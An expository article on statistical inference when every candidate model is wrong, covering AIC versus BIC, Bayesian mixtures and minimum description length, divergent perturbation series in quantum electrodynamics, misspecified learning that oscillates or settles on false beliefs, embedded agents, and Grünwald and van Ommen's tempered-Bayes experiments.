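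The same caution increases the error if the coin is slightly bent. If heads has a probability of 0.501, then after a million flips the bias is two standard errors. BIC's threshold is 3.7 standard errors, so it picks the fair coin about 96 per cent of the time. The squared error of that choice is four times the expected squared error of using the observed share of heads. To be certain of eventually identifying a fair coin, a rule has to keep raising its threshold as the number of flips grows. Some bias will always be just too small to pass, and as the threshold rises, the error from ignoring that bias becomes a larger multiple of the error from estimating it.

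Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared*, proved that no rule that is sure to find the true model in the end can also make its worst-case prediction error shrink at the fastest possible rate. Averaging the models' predictions instead of choosing one doesn't help. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe a method that nearly does both by allowing for a switch from a simple model to a complex one partway through the data. It finds the true model and falls short of the best rate only by a factor of order ln ln n. When n, the number of observations, is a million, ln ln n is 2.6 and ln n is 13.8.

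Many statisticians recommend BIC when the truth has finitely many parameters and AIC when it has infinitely many. Yang found this advice "far from being accurate" even for fitting a straight line. The bent coin, which has one parameter, is another exception. BIC may also choose the worse model when every model on the list is wrong. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* constructs pairs of regression models that fit about equally well no matter how much data there is. BIC almost always picks the one with fewer parameters, although the other predicts new data better.

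### Simplicity as a guide to prediction

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result to explain why scientists should care about simplicity. Philosophers had tended to treat simplicity as an obscure metaphysical notion. In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, Norton calls it "quite a revelation" that statisticians had built simplicity into a rule.

A family of models that includes a simpler family is at least as likely to contain the truth. Parabolas, for example, include every straight line, since a line is a parabola with no curvature. Forster and Sober argue that simple families are valuable because fitting them picks up less noise. A scientist can therefore have good reason to use a model known to be false, and can estimate how well it will predict without knowing the truth. They applied this argument to Copernicus. Ptolemy's system builds the Earth's motion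 round the Sun into separate circles for each planet, while Copernicus described it only once. His theory has fewer quantities to adjust, so it should predict better even if both fit the old observations equally well.

Critics mainly object that predictive accuracy, in Akaike's sense, is too narrow a goal. His theorem is about new data from the same source as the old. The ten-step staircase predicts well between 0 and 1, but its score does not measure how well it predicts at x = 2. Scientists want theories that hold in new circumstances, and AIC leaves out some of their evidence that a theory will. Newton could infer from the planets' distances and periods that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. He could also infer it from the planets' orbits, which keep nearly the same orientation, since a different power would make the orbits turn. The agreement between these two separate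 measurements of the power supports the law in a way that a count of parameters does not capture.

Forster and Sober themselves discussed another difficulty. After fitting the ten-step staircase, a modeller could declare the ten heights fixed and claim that the model has no adjustable parameters. This would improve its AIC score by 20 without changing its predictions. Akaike's correction is accurate for a family chosen before seeing the data, so anyone relying on the score has to know how the modeller arrived at the model as well as what it predicts.

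### Which exact hypotheses a method can settle

BIC's guarantee of finding the true model applies to a finite list of models. In 1973 the information theorist Thomas Cover gave a method for an infinite one. The data are independent measurements with an unknown mean. For each fraction, such as 1/2 or 1/3, there is a hypothesis that the mean equals it exactly, and one further hypothesis is that the mean is irrational.

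Cover's method puts the fractions in a list. At each stage, the investigator draws an interval around the average so far, making it narrower as data accumulate, and finds the first fraction on the list inside it. If that fraction comes early enough in the list, the investigator guesses it, and otherwise guesses "irrational". If the true mean is 1/3, the interval eventually excludes every fraction listed before 1/3 but still contains 1/3, so the guesses settle there. If the mean is irrational, the first fraction inside the interval comes later and later in the list. Except for a negligible set of irrational means, the investigator makes only finitely many wrong guesses with probability 1, but never knows whether the last one has already happened.

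Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, worked out what such methods can settle when a computer carries them out. For any set of fractions, a computable method can eventually get right whether the mean belongs to the set, whichever fraction the mean is, exactly when membership in the set is limit-computable. This means that some program can produce a series of guesses about each fraction that changes only finitely often and ends on the right answer.

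In one example, Leshem numbers the fractions and all computer programs, then asks whether the mean is a fraction whose number belongs to a program that eventually halts. No program can decide in general whether another will halt, but a computable method can settle the question in the limit by guessing "no" until the program halts and then changing to "yes". If the question is whether the program halts on every input, no computable method can settle it, even in the limit.

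A method can succeed for every fraction only if the set is limit-computable. If such a method receives the data 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and so on without end, its guesses must settle on the right answer for 1/3. Doing the same for each fraction produces the guesses that limit-computability requires.

Leshem concludes that the claim "science converges to the truth" has mathematical limits. These limits apply to exact answers. They don't affect a scientist who only wants a small error, because the average of the measurements approaches the true mean whether or not any program can classify that mean.

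### A guarantee that needs no true model

A forecaster can also get a guarantee about prediction without assuming that any model is true. Suppose the forecaster has a list of models and gives each a starting weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Write qᵢ(x) for the probability that model i gives to the whole sequence of data x, and wᵢ for its weight. The forecaster predicts with the weighted average of the models, updating the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. This average, or mixture, gives the whole sequence a probability of

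M(x) = w₁q₁(x) + w₂q₂(x) + …

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them, and M(x) ≥ wᵢqᵢ(x) for every model i. Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln qᵢ(x) + ln(1/wᵢ).

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities given to each observation in turn, so −ln M(x) is the forecaster's total log-loss. This total therefore exceeds model i's by at most ln(1/wᵢ). With 1,000 equally weighted models, it exceeds the best model's by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, regardless of the number of observations. Over a million observations, that is at most about 0.000007 per observation.

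The proof assumes nothing about the true process, so it holds for every possible sequence, including one that an opponent chooses to make the forecaster predict badly. But it compares the forecaster only with the models on the list. After 100 evenly split flips, the gambler with coin models of 0.6 and 0.9 has a total loss of 72.05, compared with 71.36 for the 0.6 model and 69.31 for a fair coin. The gambler's gap of 0.69 with the 0.6 model will never grow, but the gap with the fair coin will grow by about 0.020 with each flip.

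The list can include strategies as well as fixed models. Suppose 1,000 flips are evenly split for the first 500, and then 90 per cent heads. The 0.6 model loses 632 in total and the 0.9 model 765. The gambler can list every strategy that uses the 0.6 model before flip i and the 0.9 model from then on, giving each a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). Grünwald and Roos's near-solution to the conflict between AIC and BIC uses this method. The strategy that switches at flip 501 loses 519, and its weight adds at most 12.4 to the gambler's loss. The gambler therefore loses no more than 532, about 100 less than the better of the two models, although neither model is right about the first half.

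The list can even contain every prediction method that a computer could carry out. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on reasoners too small to hold an exact model of their surroundings, notes that a mixture of all these methods has a bounded loss relative to each one, even if the world isn't computable. But nobody could run this mixture, and the bound covers only predictive loss. If the list doesn't include a true model, estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may still be poor.

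Scientists usually start with a short list of hypotheses and add to it. De Heide's *Bayesian learning* (2021) shows that adding hypotheses can remove the Bayesian guarantee of converging to the truth, even after the true hypothesis has joined the list. This can happen if people endlessly add hypotheses made to fit past data. For instance, after every ten coin flips, someone could propose a hypothesis that gives the sequence so far a probability of 1 and then makes arbitrary predictions. If new hypotheses get credit for fitting old data, each will dominate for a while and mislead the gambler. De Heide's remedy is to treat each new hypothesis as though it had made the same past predictions as the gambler, so that only its later predictions count, and to limit the total weight available to new hypotheses.

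### The best description as the shortest

The mixture bound can also be read as a statement about the length of descriptions. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of them, known as minimum description length.

Any model can be used to encode data as a string of 0s and 1s. If the model gives the data probability q(x), the string is about −log₂ q(x) bits long, which is the model's total log-loss in bits. A two-part description first states the model and then encodes the data with it. A complicated model makes the second part shorter and the first part longer.

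Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 flips. Describing the flips with a fair-coin model takes 1,000 bits, one for each flip. With a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, it takes 469 bits, plus about 5 to state the probability precisely enough, for a total of 474. If there are 520 heads instead, a model with a probability of 0.52 gives a description of 998.8 bits plus 5, so the fair-coin description is shorter, even if the true probability is 0.52. With 5,200 heads in 10,000 flips, stating the probability takes about 6.6 bits and saves 11.5, so including the bias shortens the description. As with the staircases, the best model is simpler than the truth until there are enough data to justify the detail.

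Stating each parameter takes about half of log₂ n bits, which is BIC's penalty in different units. So in its standard forms, minimum description length agrees with BIC when there is a lot of data, and shares its weakness in prediction. Grünwald and Roos stress that the principle doesn't require any model to be true. A statistician who gives a simple model a short code need not believe it, and may just hope that it will predict well from little data and expect a larger model to predict better later. This avoids the problem of explaining what it means to give a high starting probability to a hypothesis known to be false.

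Description lengths can also provide evidence against a model. If a coin is fair, the probability that another code, fixed in advance, saves K bits or more over the fair-coin code is at most 2⁻ᴷ. For the coin with 900 heads, the saving was 526 bits, so the statistician can reject the fair-coin model without claiming that 0.9 is exactly right.

The choice of code affects the result, much as the choice of vocabulary did in Miller's weather example. A statistician can give a favourite model a short codeword, but then other models must have longer ones. The favourite's advantage is a fixed number of bits, so enough data will outweigh it if another model predicts better on average, whereas Miller's reversal remains however much data is collected.

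### Approximations that improve and then get worse

Better and better approximations do not always lead anywhere. Take the sum

1 − x + 2x² − 6x³ + 24x⁴ − …,

in which term n is (−1)ⁿ n! xⁿ and n! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. Mathematicians use it to approximate the integral of e⁻ᵗ/(1 + xt) over all positive t, which is 0.91563 when x is 0.1. Each term is then n/10 times the size of the one before, so the terms shrink until about the tenth and grow after that.

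| Last power of x included | Sum at x = 0.1 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90000 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.91520 | 0.0004 |
| 9 | 0.91546 | 0.0002 |
| 15 | 0.91484 | 0.0008 |
| 20 | 0.93194 | 0.016 |
| 25 | −0.196 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 200 | 199 |

Someone who had seen only the first few sums would reasonably expect them to keep improving. If x were 0.01, the terms would shrink until about the hundredth, and by then the error would be far too small to matter in practice.

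In 1952 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, gives predictions of this kind. Physicists calculate them as series in powers of the fine-structure constant α, about 1/137, which measures the strength of the electric force. If such a series converged for small positive α, it would also converge for small negative α. But if α were negative, like charges would attract. Empty space could then lower its energy without limit by producing pairs of electrons and positrons and gathering each kind in its own region, leaving no stable state for the series to describe. Dyson concluded that the series diverges for every value of α except zero. His physical argument is not a rigorous proof, but most physicists accept it. A rough estimate puts the turning point near the 137th term.

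Physicists have calculated only five terms for the electron's magnetic anomaly, the small fraction by which its magnetic strength exceeds the value from Paul Dirac's earlier equation, and the results are very accurate. Wittig (2025), in *Lepton anomalous magnetic moments*, gives the first term, α/2π, as 0.0011614 and the measured anomaly as 0.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. The five terms are roughly 1.2 × 10⁻³, 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 4 × 10⁻¹³ in size, so each is over a hundred times smaller than the one before. The fifth is about three times the uncertainty of the measurement.

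*Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (Gabrielse and Venanzoni, 2025) reports that experimenters have measured the electron's whole magnetic strength to about 1 part in 10¹³, and that calculating the fifth term alone required 12,672 diagrams, each standing for a difficult integral. Two independent calculations of that term disagreed for a time. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) describes how one team compared its numbers with the other's, diagram by diagram, and then revised its own result.

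The least certain part of the prediction is now the value of α used in the formula. *Compatibility of the Updated (g-2)_μ, (g-2)_e and PADME-Favored Couplings* (2026) lists the two best measurements of 1/α: 137.035999046 from caesium atoms and 137.035999206 from rubidium. They differ by more than five standard deviations. The predicted anomaly is slightly higher than the measured one with the caesium value and slightly lower with the rubidium value. The two predictions are about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² apart, ten times the uncertainty of the measurement. So theory and experiment agree to about one part in a trillion of the electron's magnetic strength, and physicists can't test the theory more sharply until they settle the value of α.

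If Dyson was right, calculating more terms would eventually ruin this agreement. Physicists can stop long before that, and they expect the theory to fail at very high energies anyway. But a divergent series also doesn't determine exactly what the theory predicts. In the simple example, adding e^(−1/x) to the integral changes its value at x = 0.1 by 0.00005 but leaves every term of the series unchanged, so even the full set of terms can't show which of the two functions it belongs to. If quantum electrodynamics behaves in the same way, the ambiguity is around e⁻¹³⁷, or 10⁻⁶⁰, far too small for any experiment to detect.

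## Cases where learning with wrong models never settles or settles badly

The theorems on fitting a wrong model assume that one model in the family is closest to the truth and that the learner doesn't affect the data. If either assumption fails, a learner may switch between false models forever, or settle on a belief worse than the one they started with. More data fixes some of these failures and makes others worse.

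### Two models that are equally wrong

Suppose a gambler flips a fair coin and considers only two models of it, one that gives heads a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.4. They are equally wrong, each with a divergence of 0.020. If the gambler starts with even odds, each head multiplies the odds on the 0.6 model by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. In logarithms, each flip moves the odds up or down by 0.405:

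log-odds = 0.405 × (heads − tails).

After n flips, the gap between heads and tails is typically around √n. After 10,000 flips, the gap is typically about 100, so the log-odds are about 40 from zero and the gambler favours one of the models by about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

This certainty won't last, because the log-odds follow a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often. The gambler will eventually become just as sure of the other model, then of the first again, and will keep switching forever. The reversals are easy to miss because in about 41 per cent of long runs, the same model is ahead at least nine tenths of the time.

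The average evidence per flip converges to zero, which is the right answer for two equally good models, and is only about 0.004 after 10,000 flips. But Bayes' rule adds the evidence up instead of averaging it, and the total drifts further from zero as chance imbalances between heads and tails grow. Without those imbalances the gambler would stay undecided. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, consider data that alternate strictly between two outcomes, where one model gives the first outcome a probability of 1/4 and the other gives it 3/4. The odds are even after every second observation and 3 to 1 in between, however long the sequence.

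Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how often a gambler with the 0.4 and 0.6 models stays unsure. After 1,000 flips, 27 per cent of gamblers would give both models a probability between 1 and 99 per cent. After a million flips, fewer than 1 per cent would. Nearly all the others would be almost certain of one model, half of them choosing the 0.4 model and half the 0.6 model.

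So more flips make this failure worse, although the gambler could still reject both models by checking them against the data.

If one model is even slightly less wrong, the gambler eventually settles on it, but may first become very sure of the other. Yang and Zhu replaced the 0.4 model with 0.42, which is closer to the truth. After 1,000 flips, about 15 per cent of gamblers would still assign the 0.6 model a probability above 99 per cent. The share of gamblers this sure of the 0.6 model stays above 1 per cent until about 11,600 flips. With 0.401 instead of 0.42, it would take about 5 million flips to fall to that level.

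The trouble arises because the models err in opposite directions. If the gambler compares 0.4 with 0.42 instead, the difference in divergence is still 0.0074 per flip, but the better model wins much sooner. These two models assign similar probabilities to each flip, so the evidence swings by about 0.04 per flip, compared with 0.36 for the original pair, and chance is less likely to hide the difference.

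### Near-ties between evolutionary trees

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA often find that one tree gets a probability of almost 100 per cent. When they analyse the same species with a different model, or use proteins instead of the genes that encode them, another tree may get almost 100 per cent. Yang and Zhu think near-ties may be a major reason. Calculating a tree's probability requires a model of how DNA changes along its branches. That model is always wrong, so even the true tree is combined with false assumptions and may fit only slightly better than its rivals.

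Yang and Zhu tested this with simulated DNA from four species, for which there are three possible branching trees. In the true tree, the branch separating one pair of species from the other was very short, with 0.002 expected changes per site. Some sites changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed that all sites changed at the same rate. They ran 1,000 simulations for each sequence length.

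| Sites in the sequence | Simulations in which a wrong tree got over 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

Increasing the DNA from 1,000 sites to 10,000 would have made a biologist over four times as likely to be nearly certain of a wrong tree. A million sites solved the problem. But if the four lineages split at the same moment, the three trees fit equally well and no amount of DNA helps. The false assumption about rates then makes each tree fit best with a short internal branch that never existed.

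The biologist could add the simultaneous split to the list of trees, just as the gambler could add a fair coin. Yang and Zhu note that biologists may find such a split implausible, and that once it is added, the results depend heavily on its initial probability.

Huggins and Miller (2023) propose a remedy that doesn't require a new model. The analyst creates many new datasets by sampling at random from the original one, with replacement, then calculates the posterior for each and averages them. For a gambler who has seen 5,050 heads in 10,000 flips, about 84 per cent of the resampled datasets would contain more heads than tails, so the averaged probability of the 0.6 model would be about 84 per cent. That is still too much confidence in a false model, but the gambler would know that the evidence was weak.

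### When the learner's actions produce the data

The gambler's choices don't affect the coin. But a shopkeeper who sets a price only finds out how much sells at that price. The price therefore determines which data the shopkeeper's model has to fit, and the fitted model determines the next price.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where this loop can come to rest. They combine Berk's result, that beliefs concentrate on the least false models, with the economist's idea of a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone's choice is the best one given correct beliefs about what the others do. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the learner's choice is the best one given their beliefs, and their beliefs are confined to the models that best fit the data that this choice produces. For a single learner without private information, the measure of fit is

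K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) D(Q_x‖Q_θ,x),

where σ(x) is how often the learner takes action x, Q_x is the true distribution of results after x, and Q_θ,x is the distribution that model θ predicts. An action that the learner never takes has a weight of zero, so a model can be wildly wrong about it at no cost.

In one example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenues are 68 and 20. The monopolist believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are both outside these ranges.

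If the monopolist charges only 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price. It predicts sales at 2 exactly, but it also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises the price. If the monopolist charges only 10, every line that fits best predicts a revenue of more than 50 at a price of 2, so the monopolist lowers it again. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. The best-fitting line is then 40 − (10/3) × price, which predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price. The monopolist keeps believing that the two prices are equally good, although one brings in more than three times as much as the other. More sales data won't correct this belief, but allowing a wider range of values for a and b would.

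Esponda and Pouzo proved that if a learner's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, found a stricter condition for settling on a single action: the action must be the best one under every model that ties for the best fit, because beliefs keep shifting among the tied models, as the gambler's do. If the gambler calls heads whenever the 0.6 model is ahead and tails otherwise, the gambler will never settle on either call. But if a bet is good under both models, the gambler can take it every time, even though their beliefs never settle.

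### Settling on a worse belief

Esponda and Pouzo also analyse an instructor who praises or criticises each student's first performance and then watches a second one. The two performances are actually independent and the feedback has no effect, but the instructor assumes that the second will equal the first, plus some effect of the feedback, plus luck. An instructor who praises above-average performances will see the praised students get worse on average and the criticised ones improve, because an unusually good or bad performance tends to be followed by an ordinary one. The instructor therefore concludes that praise does harm and criticism helps.

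The instructor then criticises more. Suppose the instructor loses reputation by criticising an above-average performance, and the loss is twice the amount by which the performance was above average. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises about 81 per cent of performances instead of half. The instructor believes that criticism adds 0.33 of a standard deviation and praise subtracts 1.43. Both effects are in fact zero, and more students will only make these false estimates more precise.

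Better data would help, even if the instructor kept using the same wrong model. An instructor who tossed a coin to decide between praise and criticism would give each to the same mix of students and would learn that neither has any effect.

In 2018 the economists Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack described how experience can make an overconfident person's view of the world less accurate. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) summarises this as a spiral in which the person's actions produce data that reinforce their false beliefs.

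For example, suppose a manager and a team each have a quality of 10. Output is the sum of their qualities, minus half a unit for each unit of mismatch between the team's responsibility and its quality, so the manager should match the two. The manager correctly gives the team 10 units of responsibility, and output is 20. But the manager believes their own quality is 12, so they blame the team for the disappointing output and use it to estimate the team's quality.

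| Responsibility given | Average output | Team quality that the manager infers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 8.67 |
| 8.67 | 19.33 | 7.78 |
| 7.78 | 18.89 | 7.19 |
| … | … | … |
| 6 | 18 | 6 |

If the manager had kept giving the team 10 units, the error about its quality would have stayed at 1.33, but acting on the error triples it. The manager can't detect the error by comparing predictions with results, because the final prediction, 12 + 6, is exactly right. Giving the team 10 units again would reveal it, because the manager would expect an output of 16 and get 20.

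Fudenberg and colleagues report that Heidhues and co-authors proved convergence to a unique equilibrium for a class of problems like this one, so a better starting belief doesn't help in the long run.

### Prices that undermine or confirm a model

Dai and colleagues study bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. They assume the learner uses Thompson sampling, a common method in which the learner picks a model at random according to the posterior, then takes the action that would be best if that model were true. The randomness keeps the learner experimenting for as long as they have doubts.

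One of their applications is a firm that is wrong about how strongly its customers react to price. Suppose the firm thinks average sales are either 12 − price, which makes 6 the best price, or 8 − price, which makes 4 the best. The table shows what the firm learns from each price in two cases. In the first, average sales are really 15 − 2 × price, so customers are more sensitive to price than the firm thinks. In the second, average sales are really 7.5 − ½ × price, so customers are less sensitive than it thinks.

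| Customers | Price | Average sales | 12 − price | 8 − price | Closer model | Best price under that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 − price | 4 |
| More sensitive | 4 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 12 − price | 6 |
| Less sensitive | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 2 | 12 − price | 6 |
| Less sensitive | 4 | 5.5 | 8 | 4 | 8 − price | 4 |

With the more sensitive customers, charging either price produces evidence for charging the other. Dai and colleagues call this case self-defeating and prove that the firm's beliefs fluctuate forever. The fluctuations follow a stable pattern, and here the firm ends up charging each price half the time. Its revenue is 18 at the higher price and 28 at the lower price of 4, so it loses an average of 5 per period compared with always charging the lower price.

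With the less sensitive customers, charging each price produces evidence in its favour, and the firm eventually settles permanently on one, depending on luck in the early periods. If the firm starts with even odds, it has a 50 per cent chance of settling on a price of 4, which brings in revenue of 22, even though a price of 6 would bring in 27.

If one model's predictions are closer to average sales at both prices, the firm becomes certain of that model, but it may still choose the worse price. For example, suppose sales average 4.2 at a price of 6 and 7.5 at a price of 4. Both averages are closer to the predictions of 12 − price than to the other model's, so the firm charges 6, although 4 would bring in more revenue.

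The firm could stop the fluctuations by considering every possible starting level of demand instead of just 12 and 8, and always charging the price that currently looks best. With the more sensitive customers, it would settle on a price of 5 and correctly predict sales of 5. But it would still be wrong about how customers react to price, so its revenue would be 25, when a price of 3.75 would bring in about 28.

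### Cautious updating

Most of these examples assume that the learner follows Bayes' rule exactly. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that a learner who underreacts to evidence can do better. After each observation, their learner moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update.

The fraction γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for instance as 1/n. Bervoets and colleagues proved that the learner's predictions then converge to those of the best mixture of the models, even if every model is wrong. For the gambler with the 0.4 and 0.6 models, the best mixture is half of each, which gives heads a probability of 0.5. The Bayesian gambler ends up far from this mixture almost all the time.

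To see why caution works, suppose the gambler gives the 0.6 model 90 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, a head would raise this to 93.1 per cent and a tail would lower it to 85.7 per cent, an average of 89.4. A cautious learner, who takes small steps, follows this average and moves back towards half and half. A Bayesian who sees a head and then a tail returns to exactly 90 per cent, and so has no such tendency to move back.

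The method can only mix the models on the list. If they give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, every mixture is between those values, and the cautious gambler settles on 0.6, as the Bayesian does. If γ stays constant instead of shrinking, beliefs may keep fluctuating around the best mixture, though a smaller γ keeps them closer to it. Raising each model's probability for the data to a power below 1 is another form of caution, but it normally leads to the same single model as Bayes' rule.

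Learning cautiously improves predictions, but the learner may still not identify the truth. Suppose an engineer watches a sound machine whose warning light is on two thirds of the time. The manual wrongly lists the figure as 10 per cent for a sound machine and 90 per cent for a faulty one. A Bayesian engineer becomes certain that the machine is faulty, while a cautious one settles on a 29 per cent chance that it is sound. If the manual swapped the two figures, the Bayesian would become certain that the machine is sound, and the cautious engineer would settle on a 71 per cent chance that it is. In both cases the cautious engineer correctly predicts how often the light is on.

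The theorem also covers only data that the learner doesn't affect, so it offers no guarantee to the monopolist or the manager.

### Learners inside the system they model

The gambler could avoid the tie by adding a fair coin to the list of models. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that some learners can never complete their list, because they are part of the world they are trying to model. Such a learner is smaller than the world, so it can't hold an exact model of everything. An exact model would also have to include the learner, and therefore the model itself.

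Even if a small learner knew the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, it couldn't work out most of the consequences, which it needs to apply Bayes' rule. If it doesn't know what probability a hypothesis gives to an observation, it can't tell how much the observation should change its confidence in the hypothesis.

Demski and Garrabrant list five things that can go wrong when realizability fails: the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities can be badly calibrated, and the learner can be wrong about averages, hidden quantities and causes. None of these is inevitable, and the normal curve fitted to waiting times got the average exactly right. But the gambler with tied models has the first two problems, because their beliefs never settle and flips they give a 60 per cent chance of heads come up heads only half the time. The manager is wrong about a hidden quantity,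 and the instructor is wrong about a cause.

Demski and Garrabrant say that errors about averages can be arbitrarily large. An insurer could make such an error with a model that fits almost perfectly. Suppose the insurer's least false model gives a one-in-a-million chance each year to a £1 trillion loss that can't happen. This adds only about 0.000001 a year to the log-loss, but it raises the expected annual loss by £1 million. Doubling the imaginary loss would double the error without changing the log-loss. More data wouldn't help if every model on the insurer's list included such a loss.

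A learner that cannot represent the system it is learning about may predict better if it never settles. Suppose a coin switches every 1,000 flips between a 90 per cent chance of heads and a 10 per cent chance, and the learner can only represent a coin with one fixed chance. If it uses all the data, it settles on 0.5 and has an average log loss of 0.693 nats per flip. If it uses only the last 50 flips, it never settles, but its average loss is only about 0.36. Older data make its predictions worse because they describe the coin before it switched.

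### Models that change what they describe

A model can also be wrong because people read it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road that is still being built. The builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong. Learning more about the builders won't help the mapmaker, because they will build the road somewhere else whatever route the map shows.

The mapmaker can limit the loss by publishing probabilities. Suppose the road must go either east or west, and the builders choose whichever the map makes less likely. If the map gives east a 70 per cent chance, they build west and the mapmaker's log-loss is 1.204. If it gives each direction 50 per cent, the loss is 0.693 whatever they do. This is the best the mapmaker can achieve, and it is the same loss as predicting a fair coin toss. Rock-paper-scissors players protect themselves in the same way when they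 choose each move at random a third of the time.

When people react to a forecast without trying to refute it, as most do, an accurate forecast may exist. Suppose a city publishes a daily forecast of the traffic on a bridge, and some drivers stay away when the forecast is high. If a forecast of F cars results in 1,200 − F/2 cars, then a forecast of 800 comes true. A forecaster who knows nothing about the drivers can approach that forecast by publishing the previous day's count each morning. If the first forecast is 1,200, the next ones will be 600, 900, 750, 825 and so on, getting closer to 800.

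If drivers react more strongly, so that a forecast of F results in 2,000 − 1.5F cars, a forecast of 800 still comes true, but the same method moves away from it. Starting from 808, the next forecasts would be 788, 818, 773 and 841, and the error would grow by half each day. More daily counts would help the forecaster only if he or she compared them with the forecasts drivers had seen, and so learned how drivers react.

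## Experiments in which the true rule is known

The gambler, the monopolist and the manager are worked examples, so their mistakes follow from the assumptions by arithmetic. Researchers can also make up a rule, generate data from it, and give the data to a learner whose behaviour they can't calculate in advance, such as a person or a neural network. Because they know the rule, they can measure how far the learner ends up from it.

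### Easy data that mislead a Bayesian

Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014, revised 2017) uses a rule in which y is zero on average, whatever the value of x. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to normally distributed noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero, so the point sat exactly on the true line, y = 0.

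The learner was a program that applied Bayes' rule to polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50. Every model assumed that the noise had the same spread at every x, which was false because the points at the origin had no noise. But the models included the least false one, the constant zero, which gave the right average of y everywhere and had a substantial starting probability.

The posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree instead. After 100 points, the program's average curve was still well away from zero. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorems for wrong models, because the experiment doesn't meet their conditions. When Grünwald and van Ommen gave the program only the noisy points, it did very well, so the points that lay exactly on the correct line caused the problem.

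This happens because a Bayesian predicts with a weighted average of many curves. High-degree curves that fit the data all pass close to the origin, where half the points are, and spread apart elsewhere. Their average therefore predicts a narrow range of values at the origin and a wider range elsewhere, which matches the real pattern of noise. No single model on the list can match it, because each one assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

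An example with round numbers shows how this can improve the log-loss while making the predictions worse. Suppose the best single model predicts zero with a standard deviation of 1. The noisy points then have a variance of 2, which averages to 1 with the easy points. Suppose also that a mixture has a standard deviation of 1/3 at the origin and 1 elsewhere, and that its central prediction is off by 1 at every noisy point.

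| | Best single model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss at the origin | 0.92 | −0.18 |
| Average log-loss at the noisy points | 1.92 | 2.42 |
| Average log-loss overall | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| Average squared error | 1 | 1.5 |

(For a continuous quantity, log-loss uses the height of the probability curve, which can be above 1, so the loss can be negative.)

The mixture reduces log-loss at the origin by more than it increases it elsewhere. A single model with a standard deviation of 1/3 everywhere would reduce it just as much at the origin, but its average log-loss would be 4.32, because that standard deviation is far too small for the noisy points. Bayes' rule weights each degree according to the log-loss of its mixture, so it favours high degrees, whose curves can fan out.

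In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the polynomials with up to 50 separate inputs, of which only four affected y. Until the program had about 100 data points, its squared error was around three times that of the best model. It recovered with enough data, but took much longer when they allowed 100 inputs. When the noise really was equal everywhere, going from 50 inputs to 100 made almost no difference. The results suggest that with an unlimited list of inputs the program would never recover. Grünwald and van Ommen didn't prove this, but Grünwald and John Langford had proved it for a more artificial problem of sorting items into classes. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also performed very badly on these data.

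The program's log-loss was evidence that its assumptions were wrong. If they had been right, the probability that it would beat the best single model by as much as it did after about 90 points would have been less than one in ten trillion.

### Slowing the updating

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair makes the learner react less to each observation. Before applying Bayes' rule, the learner raises the probability that each model gave to the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

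new probability ∝ starting probability × (probability of the data)^η.

This is Bayes' rule when η is 1, and the data have no effect when η is 0. In the polynomial experiment with 100 points, the repair set η, the learning rate, to about 0.4. Evidence that would normally multiply the odds on a model by 1,000 then multiplies them by only about 16. For a polynomial of fixed degree and a fixed noise level, this changes the average curve in the same way as making the prior pull the coefficients towards zero 2.5 times as strongly. The curve then follows the noise less closely and stays near the correct line.

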